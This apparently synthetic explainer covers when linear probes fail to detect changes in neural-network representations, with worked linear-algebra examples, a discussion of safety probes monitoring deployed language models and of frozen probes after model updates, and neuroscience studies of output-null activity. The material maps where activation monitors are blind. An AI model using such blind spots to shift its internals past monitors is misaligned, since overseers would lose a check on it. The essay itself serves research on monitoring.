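# Whether linear probes miss internal representational changes in neural networks

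## What is a linear probe, and what would it mean for one to miss a change?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a classifier, that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network. It tests whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a lion or whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Researchers first used probes to study how networks work, and AI companies now also use them to monitor deployed models. In both uses, a probe may miss a change in the network's internal activity, even a large one, that leaves the outputs exactly the same. Whether the probe detects such a change depends largely on geometry.

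### Representations and the readout

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called the representation, or activation vector. A list of d numbers marks a point in d-dimensional space, and in a typical language model d is a few thousand. Language models split text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and compute one vector for each token at every layer.

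After the last layer, the network uses a map called the readout, usually a matrix W, to turn its representation h into an output. Multiplying W by h gives one number for each possible output, such as each category in an image classifier or each token in a language model's vocabulary. A higher number makes that output more likely. In a language model, the readout is called the unembedding matrix.

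### How researchers fit a probe

The readout is a linear classifier, and a researcher can attach another one, called a probe, to an earlier layer. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate probe on the activity of each layer of an image classifier to predict the image's category. They blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network so that measuring the network could not alter it, and they compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

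The usual probe for a yes-or-no property is a logistic regression. It has a weight vector w, with one weight for each dimension of the representation, and an offset b. It computes a score w·h + b for a representation h by multiplying each number in h by its weight, adding up the products, and adding b. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score s into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until the probabilities match known labels as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, as the training of a deep network can.

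For example, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, built probes for four safety-related properties, including harmfulness and the presence of personal information, on two open-weight language models. For each property, Duan collected up to 1,000 labelled prompts, half of which had the property where possible, ran them through the model, and saved the activation vector at the last token of each prompt at six depths. Duan then fitted a logistic probe on 70 per cent of the prompts and tested it on the other 30 per cent, after removing exact duplicates and keeping prompts built from the same template on one side of the split.

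The held-out prompts matter because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so its success on the examples it was fitted to would not show that it had found a real pattern. A common measure of success on the held-out prompts is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

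Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far a representation lies along it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a small example that uses a cruder method than logistic regression. In a network of three neurons, a researcher averages the activity for cats in various contexts, gets something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and takes the arrow from the origin to that point as the direction for "cat". If those three numbers were the weights of a probe, the second neuron would have a weight of zero, so its activity could change by any amount without changing the score.

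*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) sets out the arguments for using a linear probe. Given enough data, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task by itself, whatever network it is applied to, so its accuracy reflects the probe as much as the network. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it assumes that the network represents the property along straight directions, and it will miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly. The assumption is safest at a classifier's final layer, where the categories have to be linearly separable for the network's own readout.

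Even a good linear probe measures only the information in a layer that a linear classifier can use. Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, which are their only source. Yet Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% near the output, because the layers were rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. They also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training, and its random layers already cut the error from 8% to 2%. High accuracy therefore shows that a property is linearly available at a layer, but not that the network learned to put it there, let alone that the output depends on it.

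In 2026 the main practical use of probes is monitoring. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes that now guard Google's public Gemini models against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic for cyber-related requests and escalates what it flags to a separate classifier. This arrangement is modelled on the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed its activations. A more pressing reason to read those activations, given by Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down.

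### Two ways for an output to survive an internal change

We can picture a representation with three numbers as a balloon's position: its height, distance east and distance north, in kilometres. The output is an altimeter that reads only the height, so W = (1, 0, 0). When the wind carries the balloon from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 5, −3), it ends up five kilometres away, four to the east and three to the south, but the altimeter reads 2 the whole way.

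The null space of W is the set of all changes that W maps to zero. Here it is the horizontal plane, which contains every change of the form (0, a, b). The row space, here the vertical line, is the set of all directions at right angles to the null space, and W's output depends only on the part of a representation that lies in it. Any representation splits into a row-space part and a null-space part in exactly one way. For example, (2, 5, −3) is (2, 0, 0) plus (0, 5, −3). Neuroscientists make the same split in recordings of brain activity and call the parts output-potent and output-null.

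The balloon's drift is a null-space change, meaning that the readout itself stays fixed and the balloon moves only in directions that don't affect the readout's output. A probe is also a linear map, with a single row, so it has its own null space, which may differ from the readout's. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) gives the balloon a score of 2 before and after the drift, so it misses the drift completely, as the altimeter does. With weights (0, 1, 0), the score rises from 1 to 5. The algebra shows which changes a given probe can't detect, but not which kind of probe tends to result from training.

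An output can also stay the same because a later part of the network has changed to match. Suppose further training swaps the first two coordinates, so that (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 2, 0), and also changes the readout from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The output is still 2, and we call this a compensated change. In general, if an invertible matrix A transforms every representation h into Ah and the new readout is WA⁻¹, then the output is WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, as before. Swaps, rotations and changes of scale can all leave the output unchanged in this way, however large they are.

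Applying the old readout to the new representation distinguishes a null-space change from compensation at the last layer. The old readout still gives 2 for the drifting balloon, but it gives 1 after the swap, so it would have detected that change if it hadn't been replaced. Null-space changes can occur between two inputs to the same network or between two versions of it, while compensation requires a change of weights. A real update can combine the two, and it usually alters the outputs a little as well. The distinction is less clear in earlier layers, because everything downstream acts as the readout and most of it isn't linear.

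### Fixed and refitted probes

What a probe detects after a network changes depends on whether and how researchers retrain it. A fixed probe keeps its old weights and offset, while a refitted probe is trained from scratch on the new representations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares both kinds with an intermediate option, "continuously updated" probes, which start from their current weights and train for a few more steps after each update of the model.

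Fixed and refitted probes can respond differently to the swap. The output of a fixed probe with weights (1, 0, 0) drops from 2 to 1 although the network's output is unchanged, which is a false alarm if the owner cares only about behaviour. A refitted probe can learn the weights (0, 1, 0) and output 2 again. Its accuracy would be the same before and after the swap, so anyone who compared only the accuracies would conclude that the network hadn't changed internally, though comparing the weights would reveal the change. In the balloon example, the fixed probe acts like an altimeter and its reading stays the same as the balloon drifts, so neither kind of probe is more sensitive in general.

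Monitoring in practice tends to use fixed probes, because refitting requires labelled examples and someone has to know it is needed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe the awkward case in which a company fits a probe, chooses a threshold above which a prompt counts as suspicious, and freezes both. The company then receives a new version of the underlying model on a schedule it doesn't control.

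### Three meanings of "missing a change"

Saying that a probe missed a change is ambiguous unless we specify which of its readings stayed the same. For example, a probe might give three harmless prompts scores of −3, −2 and −1 and three harmful ones scores of 2, 3 and 4, with a threshold of 1.

In the strictest sense, a probe misses a change when the representation of a single input moves but its score stays the same, as an altimeter's reading does when a balloon drifts sideways at a constant height. If no input's score changes, no statistic computed from the scores can reveal the change.

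In a weaker sense, a probe misses a change when the distribution of its scores stays the same. If the harmless prompts at −3 and −1 swap scores, two individual scores change but a histogram of all six does not, so someone who watches only the histogram misses the change. The histogram also stays the same if the harmless prompt at −1 swaps scores with the harmful one at 2, even though the scores then separate the two classes less well and the AUC falls from 1 to 0.89.

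The third meaning concerns accuracy, where the choice of measure matters. Adding 2.5 to every score leaves each harmful prompt ranked above each harmless one, so the AUC remains a perfect 1. But it also raises one of the three harmless prompts to 1.5, which is over the threshold and sets off an alarm. Shire and Kim build their study on the fact that a uniform shift preserves the ranking but can still carry harmless prompts across a fixed threshold. An owner who checks only the AUC would conclude that the probe was unaffected, even though some users' ordinary requests were now blocked.

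None of this shows how often probes miss changes in practice. A network may never change along the directions in a probe's null space, and a direction that some probe could miss in principle may be one that every probe fitted to real data would detect. Experiments need to test whether, when a real network's representations change but its behavior doesn't, the change lies in directions that fitted probes don't detect, and which of the probes' readings stay the same when it does.

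## Under what conditions is a probe blind to a change?

When the balloon drifted sideways, a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) missed the drift, while one with weights (0, 1, 0) detected it. A probe misses every null-space change if and only if its weight vector lies in the row space of the readout. Probes fitted to real data almost never meet this condition exactly, so in practice it matters how far their weight vectors depart from the row space and in which directions.

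### The condition and its proof

Suppose a network's output is Wh and a probe's score is w·h + b. If the representation moves from h to h + δ while W stays fixed, the output changes by Wδ and the score changes by w·δ. When δ is in the null space of W, the output stays the same, and the probe misses the change in the representation if w·δ is also zero.

If w lies in the row space, it is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so w = Wᵀc for some list of coefficients c. For any null-space change δ, w·δ = c·(Wδ) = 0, so the score stays the same however large the change is.

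For the converse, split w into two perpendicular parts, w_R in the row space and w_N in the null space. The change δ = w_N lies in the null space and moves the score by w·w_N, which equals the squared length of w_N. This is zero only if w_N is zero, so any probe that is not entirely in the row space responds to at least one null-space change.

*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) gives the matrix that makes the split, P_W = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W. Here ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some rows of W are redundant. P_W h is the part of a representation h that the readout uses, and (I − P_W)h is the rest. The same matrix splits a weight vector w, whose null-space part is w_N = (I − P_W)w. A null-space change δ moves the score by exactly w_N·δ.

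A probe that fails the condition still misses most null-space changes. If d is 1,000 and W has rank 10, the null space has 990 dimensions. Within it, a single probe responds only to movement along w_N and misses movement in the other 989 dimensions. Each added probe covers at most one more dimension, so detecting every null-space change would take at least 990 probes.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the set of changes that no probe in a bank can detect. They built a bank of eight probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm. The fraction of a ninth probe's weight vector, for privacy violations, that lay within the directions the bank reads was 0.014. When they transferred the privacy probe to a smaller Qwen model using only those directions, its AUC was 0.68, compared with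 0.95 using the full activation vectors. Lee and Kondor attribute the probe's still being well above chance to correlations between concepts like privacy violations and those in the bank. Geometric overlap can therefore understate what a bank detects on real data.

The condition changes slightly for networks that output probabilities. Most classifiers and language models pass Wh through a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total, so adding the same amount to every entry of Wh leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose W has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The change δ = (0, 0, 1) raises both entries of Wh by 1, which preserves the probabilities, but it also raises the score of a probe that copies the first row of W. A probe misses every change that preserves the probabilities only if its weights are a linear combination of *differences* between rows of W.

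The same reasoning applies to probes that choose among several classes. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that the predictions of a linear probe with K classes depend on at most K − 1 directions. A probe that picks one of 11 positions in a text therefore uses at most ten directions of a representation with 1,024 or more dimensions. Any movement at right angles to those ten leaves its predictions unchanged.

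### How much a nearly blind probe detects

Suppose d is still 1,000 and the rank of W is still 10, and that w has length 1 with a null-space part of length 0.1, so it makes an angle of about 6 degrees with the row space. Suppose also that δ has length 10 and points in a random direction within the null space. The squares of the 990 components of a random unit vector in the null space add up to 1, so its component along any particular direction there is typically about 1/√990. The score therefore typically shifts by 0.1 × 10 / √990, or about 0.03.

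Suppose that the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that every input's representation moves by the same δ. The average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n, so the shift reaches three standard errors when n is 9 × 990, or about 8,900 examples. Detecting the shift takes this many examples even though the representations move substantially. If the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, which would give the scores their standard deviation of 1, a typical representation lies √1,000 ≈ 32 from the average one, and every representation has moved by almost a third of that distance.

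The figure of 8,900 assumes the old average is exact. Comparing two fresh samples of equal size would take about twice as many examples in each. But an owner who can run the *same* inputs through both versions of the network needs very few examples, because subtracting each input's old score from its new one removes the variation between inputs and leaves the 0.03 change.

The direction of the change matters even more than its size. If δ points along w_N, the shift is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and nine examples are enough to detect it. A probe with random weights has a null-space part of length 0.995 and needs about 90 examples to detect a random change of length 10. A probe at 6 degrees to the row space is therefore nearly blind to changes that have no particular relation to it. The changes that training produces may or may not be of this kind.

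### Why training tilts a probe out of the row space

Correlated noise usually keeps a probe out of the row space, even when the readout uses the probed property to produce the output. The effect is easiest to work out for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that treats the classes as clouds of points with the same shape. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average representations and Σ is the covariance matrix of the variation within each class.

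Suppose a representation has two coordinates and the readout is W = (1, 0), so the second coordinate has no effect on the output. The classes differ only in the first coordinate, Δμ = (1, 0), and both coordinates have noise with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate contains no information about the class on its own, but the probe uses it to estimate the noise in the first coordinate and subtracts that estimate. This reduces the score's noise variance from 1 to 0.36. If the noise is Gaussian, the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

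The improvement makes the probe sensitive to null-space changes. The probe's null-space part now makes up 62 per cent of its length, and raising the second coordinate by 1 lowers the score by 0.8 without changing the output.

Neuroscientists know this effect from decoding brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe two channels. The first records a signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. The best weights are (1, −1), so the channel without the signal gets a weight of the same size as the channel with it. In another of their examples, the classes differ only in the first channel, but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2).

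They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and compared the weights of fitted classifiers with the true pattern of the signal across channels. The correlation was 0.44 without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and 0.65 or 0.76 with it, depending on the type of penalty. The weights also varied considerably between datasets. Haufe and colleagues report that even recordings from one person in one session often give considerably different weights. Two probes for the same property may therefore respond to different null-space changes.

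In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) describe another source of arbitrariness. When two measurements are almost equally informative, the fitting procedure may pick one and neglect the other. If one lay in the row space and the other in the null space, that choice would largely determine what the probe could detect.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found the same tilt in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Because the weights of their probes did not point along the difference between the classes, they built their steering directions from class averages instead.

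Haufe and colleagues show how to recover the signal's true pattern from a classifier's weights. For a single probe, their correction multiplies w by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example with correlation 0.8, this turns (1, −0.8) back into a multiple of (1, 0). The corrected weights show where the signal is, which is what a neuroscientist wants to know. The uncorrected weights show which changes will move the score, since the score is computed from them.

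The tilt can also have the opposite effect. With the same noise but Δμ = (1, 0.8), the weights are proportional to (1, 0). The classes now also differ in the null space, but the probe is exactly blind to that difference because the second coordinate adds no information about the class once the first is known. A class difference in the null space therefore doesn't imply that a probe will respond to changes there.

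Even with uncorrelated noise, a limited number of examples would keep a probe from lying entirely in the row space. Suppose there are 1,000 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the true difference between the classes has length 2 and lies wholly in a ten-dimensional row space. A researcher uses the difference between the averages of 500 examples per class as the probe's weights. Each weight has a standard error of √(2/500) ≈ 0.06. Over the 990 null-space dimensions, these errors add up to a vector of length about 2, as long as the true difference. The fitted probe's null-space component is then about 70 per cent as long as the whole probe, by chance alone. Exact blindness is therefore a limiting case, and researchers have to measure the angle between real probes and the directions that a network uses.

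### Fixed and refitted probes under both kinds of change

The table shows how fixed and refitted probes respond to a null-space change and to a compensated change, in which an invertible matrix A maps every h to Ah.

| | Null-space change (W stays the same) | Compensated change (W becomes WA⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probe** | Each score moves by w_N·δ, so no score moves if w lies in the row space | The score becomes w·Ah + b, which usually differs from the old score although the output does not |
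| **Refitted probe** | Accuracy changes only if the classes become easier or harder to separate linearly; the new offset absorbs a shift common to all inputs | Accuracy stays the same without regularisation; with a penalty on squared weights it stays the same under rotations but can change under uneven stretching |

The two-coordinate example shows how a refitted probe can detect a null-space change. If an update sets the second coordinate to zero for every input, the output does not change, but a refitted probe can no longer cancel the noise, and its AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.76. The AUC of the fixed probe with weights (1, −0.8) falls by the same amount. If the update had instead added 5 to the second coordinate for every input, the fixed probe's scores would all have dropped by 4, while a refitted probe would have learned a new offset and performed as before.

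Compensated changes are harder for refitted probes to detect. If the change turns h into Ah, then for any old weight vector w, the new vector w′ = A⁻ᵀw (where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A) gives the same score, since w′·Ah = w·h. Linear probes can therefore produce exactly the same sets of scores before and after the change. The best achievable fit is the same, and if that fit is unique, so are the scores on held-out examples. Lee and Kondor state that for any invertible map g, including one that adds a constant, the probe f′ = f∘g⁻¹ gives every input the same score as the old probe f, because it undoes the map before applying f.

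This argument requires that the refitted probe can use any weights. Lee and Kondor applied 20 random invertible maps to synthetic data with 64 dimensions. When they used a formula to convert quadratic probes, which also use products of coordinates, to the new coordinates, the probes' scores stayed the same to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to 50 terms chosen in the old coordinates did worse under all 20 maps than simply predicting the average. A probe limited to a few chosen neurons can therefore lose accuracy under a rotation that an ordinary linear probe would miss.

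Regularisation also breaks the invariance, because it makes the size of a coordinate matter. A linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on squared weights has weights (C + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz/M, where X holds the centred activity for M inputs, C is its covariance matrix and z holds the target values (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*). If a coordinate has variance v and is uncorrelated with the others, the penalty multiplies its contribution to the prediction by v/(v + λ).

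Suppose λ is 0.1 and an update makes one coordinate ten times smaller and the later weights ten times larger to compensate. The coordinate's variance falls from 1 to 0.01, and the factor falls from 0.91 to 0.09. The coordinate still carries the same information, but the refitted probe now makes little use of it, and the probe's accuracy may drop. Harvey and colleagues note that rotations and shifts have no such effect, provided the probe has an offset.

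Gradient descent can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that gradient descent first learns along the directions in which the data vary most. If training stops early, or if there are more weights than examples, the result depends on the scale of each direction. The usual language-model probe has thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, so its accuracy could change when the representation is stretched unevenly, even though no information was lost or gained.

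Refitted linear probes also miss information that no linear classifier can use. Lee and Kondor embedded two yes-or-no variables in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could detect when the variables were equal. A linear probe scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and a quadratic probe scored 100 per cent. If an update removed both variables from the network, a linear probe for equality would perform as badly as before.

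The choice of measure can hide a change that moved the scores. If a change moves all representations by the same δ, a fixed probe's scores all shift by the same amount, which leaves its AUC unchanged even if δ points along w. The average score would reveal the shift.

### What depends on the choice of coordinates

Whether a change δ leaves a probe's output alone does not depend on the coordinates we use for the representation. δ is in the null space exactly when Wδ = 0, and checking this involves no lengths or angles. The sensitivity calculation, however, relied on the size of the part of a change that lies in the probe's null space, and that size does depend on the coordinates. The row space, as a part of the representation, also depends on them, because it is the set of directions at right angles to the null space, and a change of coordinates can alter which directions are at right angles.

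If W = (1, 0) and h = (2, 1), the row-space part of h is (2, 0) and the null-space part is (0, 1). If we change coordinates by replacing the second number with the sum of the two, the state becomes (2, 3), the readout is still (1, 0), and the row-space part is again (2, 0). But (2, 0) in the new coordinates is (2, −2) in the old ones, so the "part that affects the output" is now a different state, although the null direction (0, 1) is the same in both.

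Rescaling a coordinate can change a probe's apparent blindness just as much. With W = (1, 0), a probe with weights (1, 0.1) is close to the row space. If we record the second coordinate at a hundredth of its size, the weights that give the same scores are (1, 10), and the probe is nearly at right angles to the row space. The probe behaves identically in both cases, because a movement of 10 along the old second coordinate becomes 0.1 along the new one, and the score shifts by 1 either way. The angle between a probe and a readout is therefore informative only if the coordinates have comparable scales. The shift in the score divided by the scores' standard deviation is the same in any coordinates.

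Exact blindness doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates either. If w = Wᵀc, then A⁻ᵀw = (WA⁻¹)ᵀc, so a probe in the row space of the old readout corresponds to a probe in the row space of the new readout.

Lee and Kondor treat two representations as equivalent if they differ only by a change that the probes cannot detect. They work with the resulting equivalence classes, which form a quotient space, so they don't need to choose a complement. They prove that if two models' probes compute the same set of linear functions of the inputs, the models' quotient spaces match exactly, even if the full representations have different numbers of dimensions.

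They also show when an output can survive a change in the representations only if the readout changes to compensate. Suppose that two networks of the same width give identical output scores on inputs whose representations span all d dimensions, and that both readouts have rank d. Then a unique invertible matrix maps one network's representations to the other's, and the readouts differ to match. A rank-d readout maps only the zero vector to zero, so any change to the final-layer representations that preserves the output must come with a compensating change in the readout. The theorem can apply to language models because their vocabularies have many more tokens than their representations have dimensions.

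Outputs are rarely identical in practice, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the outputs differ by at most ε (as a root mean square), the representations match up to a linear map with an error of at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the second network's readout scales any direction. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, the error could be as large as 10. A readout that acts very weakly on some directions therefore allows almost as much undetected change as one with a null space.

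Researchers disagree about whether a compensated change should count as a change. Lee and Kondor argue that a probe meant to describe the information in a network should give equivalent results under any invertible linear map, since the map may leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues accept that such a map doesn't seem to alter how a network operates, but they would ignore only rotations and uniform changes of scale. They argue that an uneven stretch would change how further training proceeds, and that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large-scale directions, which suggests that the scales are meaningful. Lee and Kondor's standard suits an owner who cares only about what the current model computes. Kornblith and colleagues' standard seems safer for a model that will be trained further, because a stretch that is harmless today can affect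 what the model learns next.

### When the later layers are nonlinear

In the middle of a network, no single matrix W stands between the representation and the output. Let ψ be the function that all the later layers compute together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define the behavioural null space of ψ, with respect to a set X of activations, as

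N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

If ψ is multiplication by W, this set is the null space of W, whatever X contains. Otherwise, the set depends on X, and adding activations to X can only remove changes from it.

The set of null changes also need not be a subspace. Suppose that ψ is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and that X contains all numbers from −5 to −3. Adding 2 to any of them leaves the output at zero, but adding 4 makes some of them positive. A change can therefore be null while twice that change is not, so no projection matrix like P_W can separate the null part of a representation from the rest.

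A modified blindness condition still applies. A probe misses every change in N(ψ, X) exactly when w·v = 0 for every v in the set. This is often harder to satisfy than in the linear case. In the ReLU example, the set contains −1, so the only blind probe has a weight of zero. Any other probe on that neuron responds to changes that don't affect the ReLU's output. With a linear readout of the same neuron, every probe would be blind, because the null space would contain only zero.

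A change at one layer that leaves the network's output the same can still affect the layers in between, for instance by raising the activity of two neurons whose effects on the output cancel. A probe at one of those layers might then detect a change that a probe at the starting layer missed.

Grant and colleagues warn that an edit to a network's activations may be null in some contexts and not in others. They built a small classifier with three classes, A, B and C, in which a number supplied by the context contributes to the score for C. After one of their edits, the network predicts A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, the number would have to be at least 1 to switch the prediction to C. A researcher who tested the edit only at low values would have classified it as null. Ruling out such cases would require testing every possible context, which Grant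 and colleagues consider infeasible, so a claim that a change is null in a real network holds only for the activations and contexts tested.

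## What have brain recordings shown about activity that does not reach the output?

Neurons in motor cortex, a part of the brain that drives movement, become active well before a movement begins. In a standard experiment, a monkey sees a target but must wait for a signal before reaching for it. During the wait, many of the neurons that will take part in the reach already fire at rates that depend on where the target is, yet the arm muscles stay still. Attempts to explain why this activity doesn't move the arm provide evidence on whether a real network uses the null space of its readout.

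In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed that preparatory activity doesn't move the muscles because its effects on them cancel out. The older explanation was that it is a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to move the muscles. To see how effects can cancel, suppose one neuron excites a muscle and another inhibits it equally strongly, so that W = (1, −1). If both neurons fire 10 more spikes per second, the muscle's total input stays the same, but if only the first one does, the input rises by 10. Kaufman and colleagues called patterns like the joint increase output-null and patterns like the single increase output-potent, and other neuroscientists adopted the terms.

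The researchers could not measure W directly in a monkey's brain, so they estimated it. They recorded from primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex, and reduced the recordings to principal components, the weighted combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation. They then regressed the muscles' electrical activity on these components, using data from the movement period only. When they applied the fitted weights to the waiting period, the predicted muscle activity was close to zero, and most of the variance in neural activity lay in the null space. The fitted W is in effect a set of linear probes, one for each muscle, and these probes missed most of the preparatory activity.

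### Objections to the estimated readout

In a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, Lebedev (2017) pointed out that an older method using the same arithmetic had produced a different result. In the 1980s, Georgopoulos and colleagues represented each neuron as an arrow scaled by its firing rate, and added the arrows. In a similar task, the sum pointed toward the coming reach during the wait, so at least some of the preparatory activity was output-potent for their readout.

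Lebedev suspects that the difference comes from where the monkeys could look. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep looking at a central spot during the wait, while Georgopoulos's could look anywhere. Neurons in both areas respond to gaze and attention, so activity in the supposed null space might reflect these rather than a mechanism that prevents premature movement. Lebedev also considers that Georgopoulos's monkeys may have looked at the target during both the wait and the reach, in which case the arrows could have agreed for reasons unrelated to the arm.

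The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Georgopoulos's readout gives a direction while Kaufman's gives muscle activity, and the two readouts can have different null spaces.

Lebedev's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that regression weights reflect correlations, and a neuron can correlate with a muscle without influencing it if both receive input from a common source. *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum* raises the same problem because its theory depends on the weight assigned to each neuron, which researchers get by fitting a model to movements, not from anatomy.

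### Separate dimensions for preparation and movement

Kaufman's result did not show whether preparation uses the same dimensions as movement, except for the few that drive muscles, or entirely different ones. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* by recording 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during reaches to eight targets. They computed the top ten principal components separately for a 300-millisecond window of preparation and another of movement.

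The alignment index is the share of preparatory variance captured by the ten movement components, divided by the share captured by the ten preparatory components. If these shares were 8 and 80 per cent, the index would be 0.1. It is 1 if the two sets of components span the same space and 0 if the spaces are at right angles.

The index was close to zero in both monkeys. This could happen by chance, because two randomly oriented dimensions in a high-dimensional space are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, as *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* notes. Elsayed and colleagues therefore compared the real index with those for random sets of ten dimensions drawn from the space that the recorded activity occupied, and the real index was lower. Separate groups of neurons could not explain the result, since most neurons were active in both periods.

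Activity in the preparatory subspace predicted activity in the movement subspace, even though the two were nearly at right angles. A linear regression from two preparatory dimensions to four movement dimensions had an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. A probe fitted to preparatory activity could therefore decode the plan easily, while a probe confined to the movement dimensions would miss it. Elsayed and colleagues warn against the common practice of training a decoder (neuroscientists' word for a probe) on activity from one period and using it to interpret activity from another.

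Their result implies Kaufman's, because preparatory dimensions at right angles to all the movement dimensions are also at right angles to the few that drive muscles. But it also reveals a weakness in the regression, which can estimate how the muscles respond to a direction only if activity varies along that direction in the data. If activity hardly varies along the preparatory directions during movement, data from that period contain little information about whether the muscles would respond to them. The muscles' stillness during the wait doesn't establish cancellation either, because a closed gate between cortex and muscle would also keep them still.

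Neural activity that does not affect the output now may still affect it later. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) presents a model in which 200 neurons control a two-jointed arm. The network's state just before a reach produces almost no force then, but it determines the forces that follow. Kao and colleagues call such activity "prospectively potent". Errors in about eight dimensions of this starting state affect the movement. Errors in other directions either die out or change the neurons' later activity in ways that cancel at the readout.

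The model also shows that activity almost entirely in the readout's null space can still move the arm. Kao and colleagues chose a readout whose null space contained the final preparatory states, but the activity leading to those states still produced small outputs. The arm's mechanics accumulated these into a substantial drift of the hand, so they had to set the output to zero during preparation.

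### Gates and gain in the control of the eyes

Gating does occur in the control of rapid eye movements. Brainstem cells called omnipause neurons block these movements until the cells stop firing, so preparatory activity can build up in any direction in neural activity space without moving the eyes.

In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) found evidence for a third mechanism in smooth pursuit, the slower eye movement that follows a moving object. They propose that the relevant area of cortex sets a gain, a factor that multiplies the signal from visual motion. While a monkey stares at a stationary spot, there is no motion signal to multiply, so the gain can rise without moving the eyes.

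To test this, they moved the spot for 50 milliseconds at different times during the wait. The same small movement produced a larger eye response later in the wait, when preparatory firing was also higher. Responses were also larger when the monkeys had reason to expect fast targets, averaging 3.02 degrees per second, compared with 2.27 when they expected slow ones. Darlington and Lisberger also report that the preparatory activity predicts movement when none is occurring, which is evidence against a null-space explanation in this area.

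A probe fitted during pursuit could therefore wrongly detect pursuit during the wait, and one fitted during a reach would miss the preparation for it. A rise in gain also stops being null once the spot moves, because it then affects the eyes.

The two accounts need not conflict, since one concerns eye movements and the other arm movements, and Lebedev notes that Kaufman and colleagues seemed to think the brain controls these differently. Darlington and Lisberger also present gain control as one of several possible mechanisms.

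### Recordings across the mouse brain

*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) extended the null-space analysis far beyond motor cortex. The researchers recorded 15,406 units, mostly single neurons, across 51 brain regions in 15 mice. The mice watched a moving pattern whose speed fluctuated, and licked a spout when they detected a lasting increase in speed.

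For each region, the researchers defined movement dimensions as those in which activity best matched activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and movement-null dimensions as those at right angles to these. They left out regions where the match was poor (R² below 0.8). In all the remaining regions, activity stayed in the movement-null dimensions before a lick, then switched to the movement dimensions shortly after the lick began. The switch happened almost simultaneously across the brain.

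Evidence about whether to act also accumulated in the null dimensions. In most regions beyond the early visual system, a brief increase in the pattern's speed pushed activity along the main movement-null dimension, and two increases in succession pushed it further. No group of regions showed a similar push along the main movement dimension, so a probe for licking would miss the accumulating evidence.

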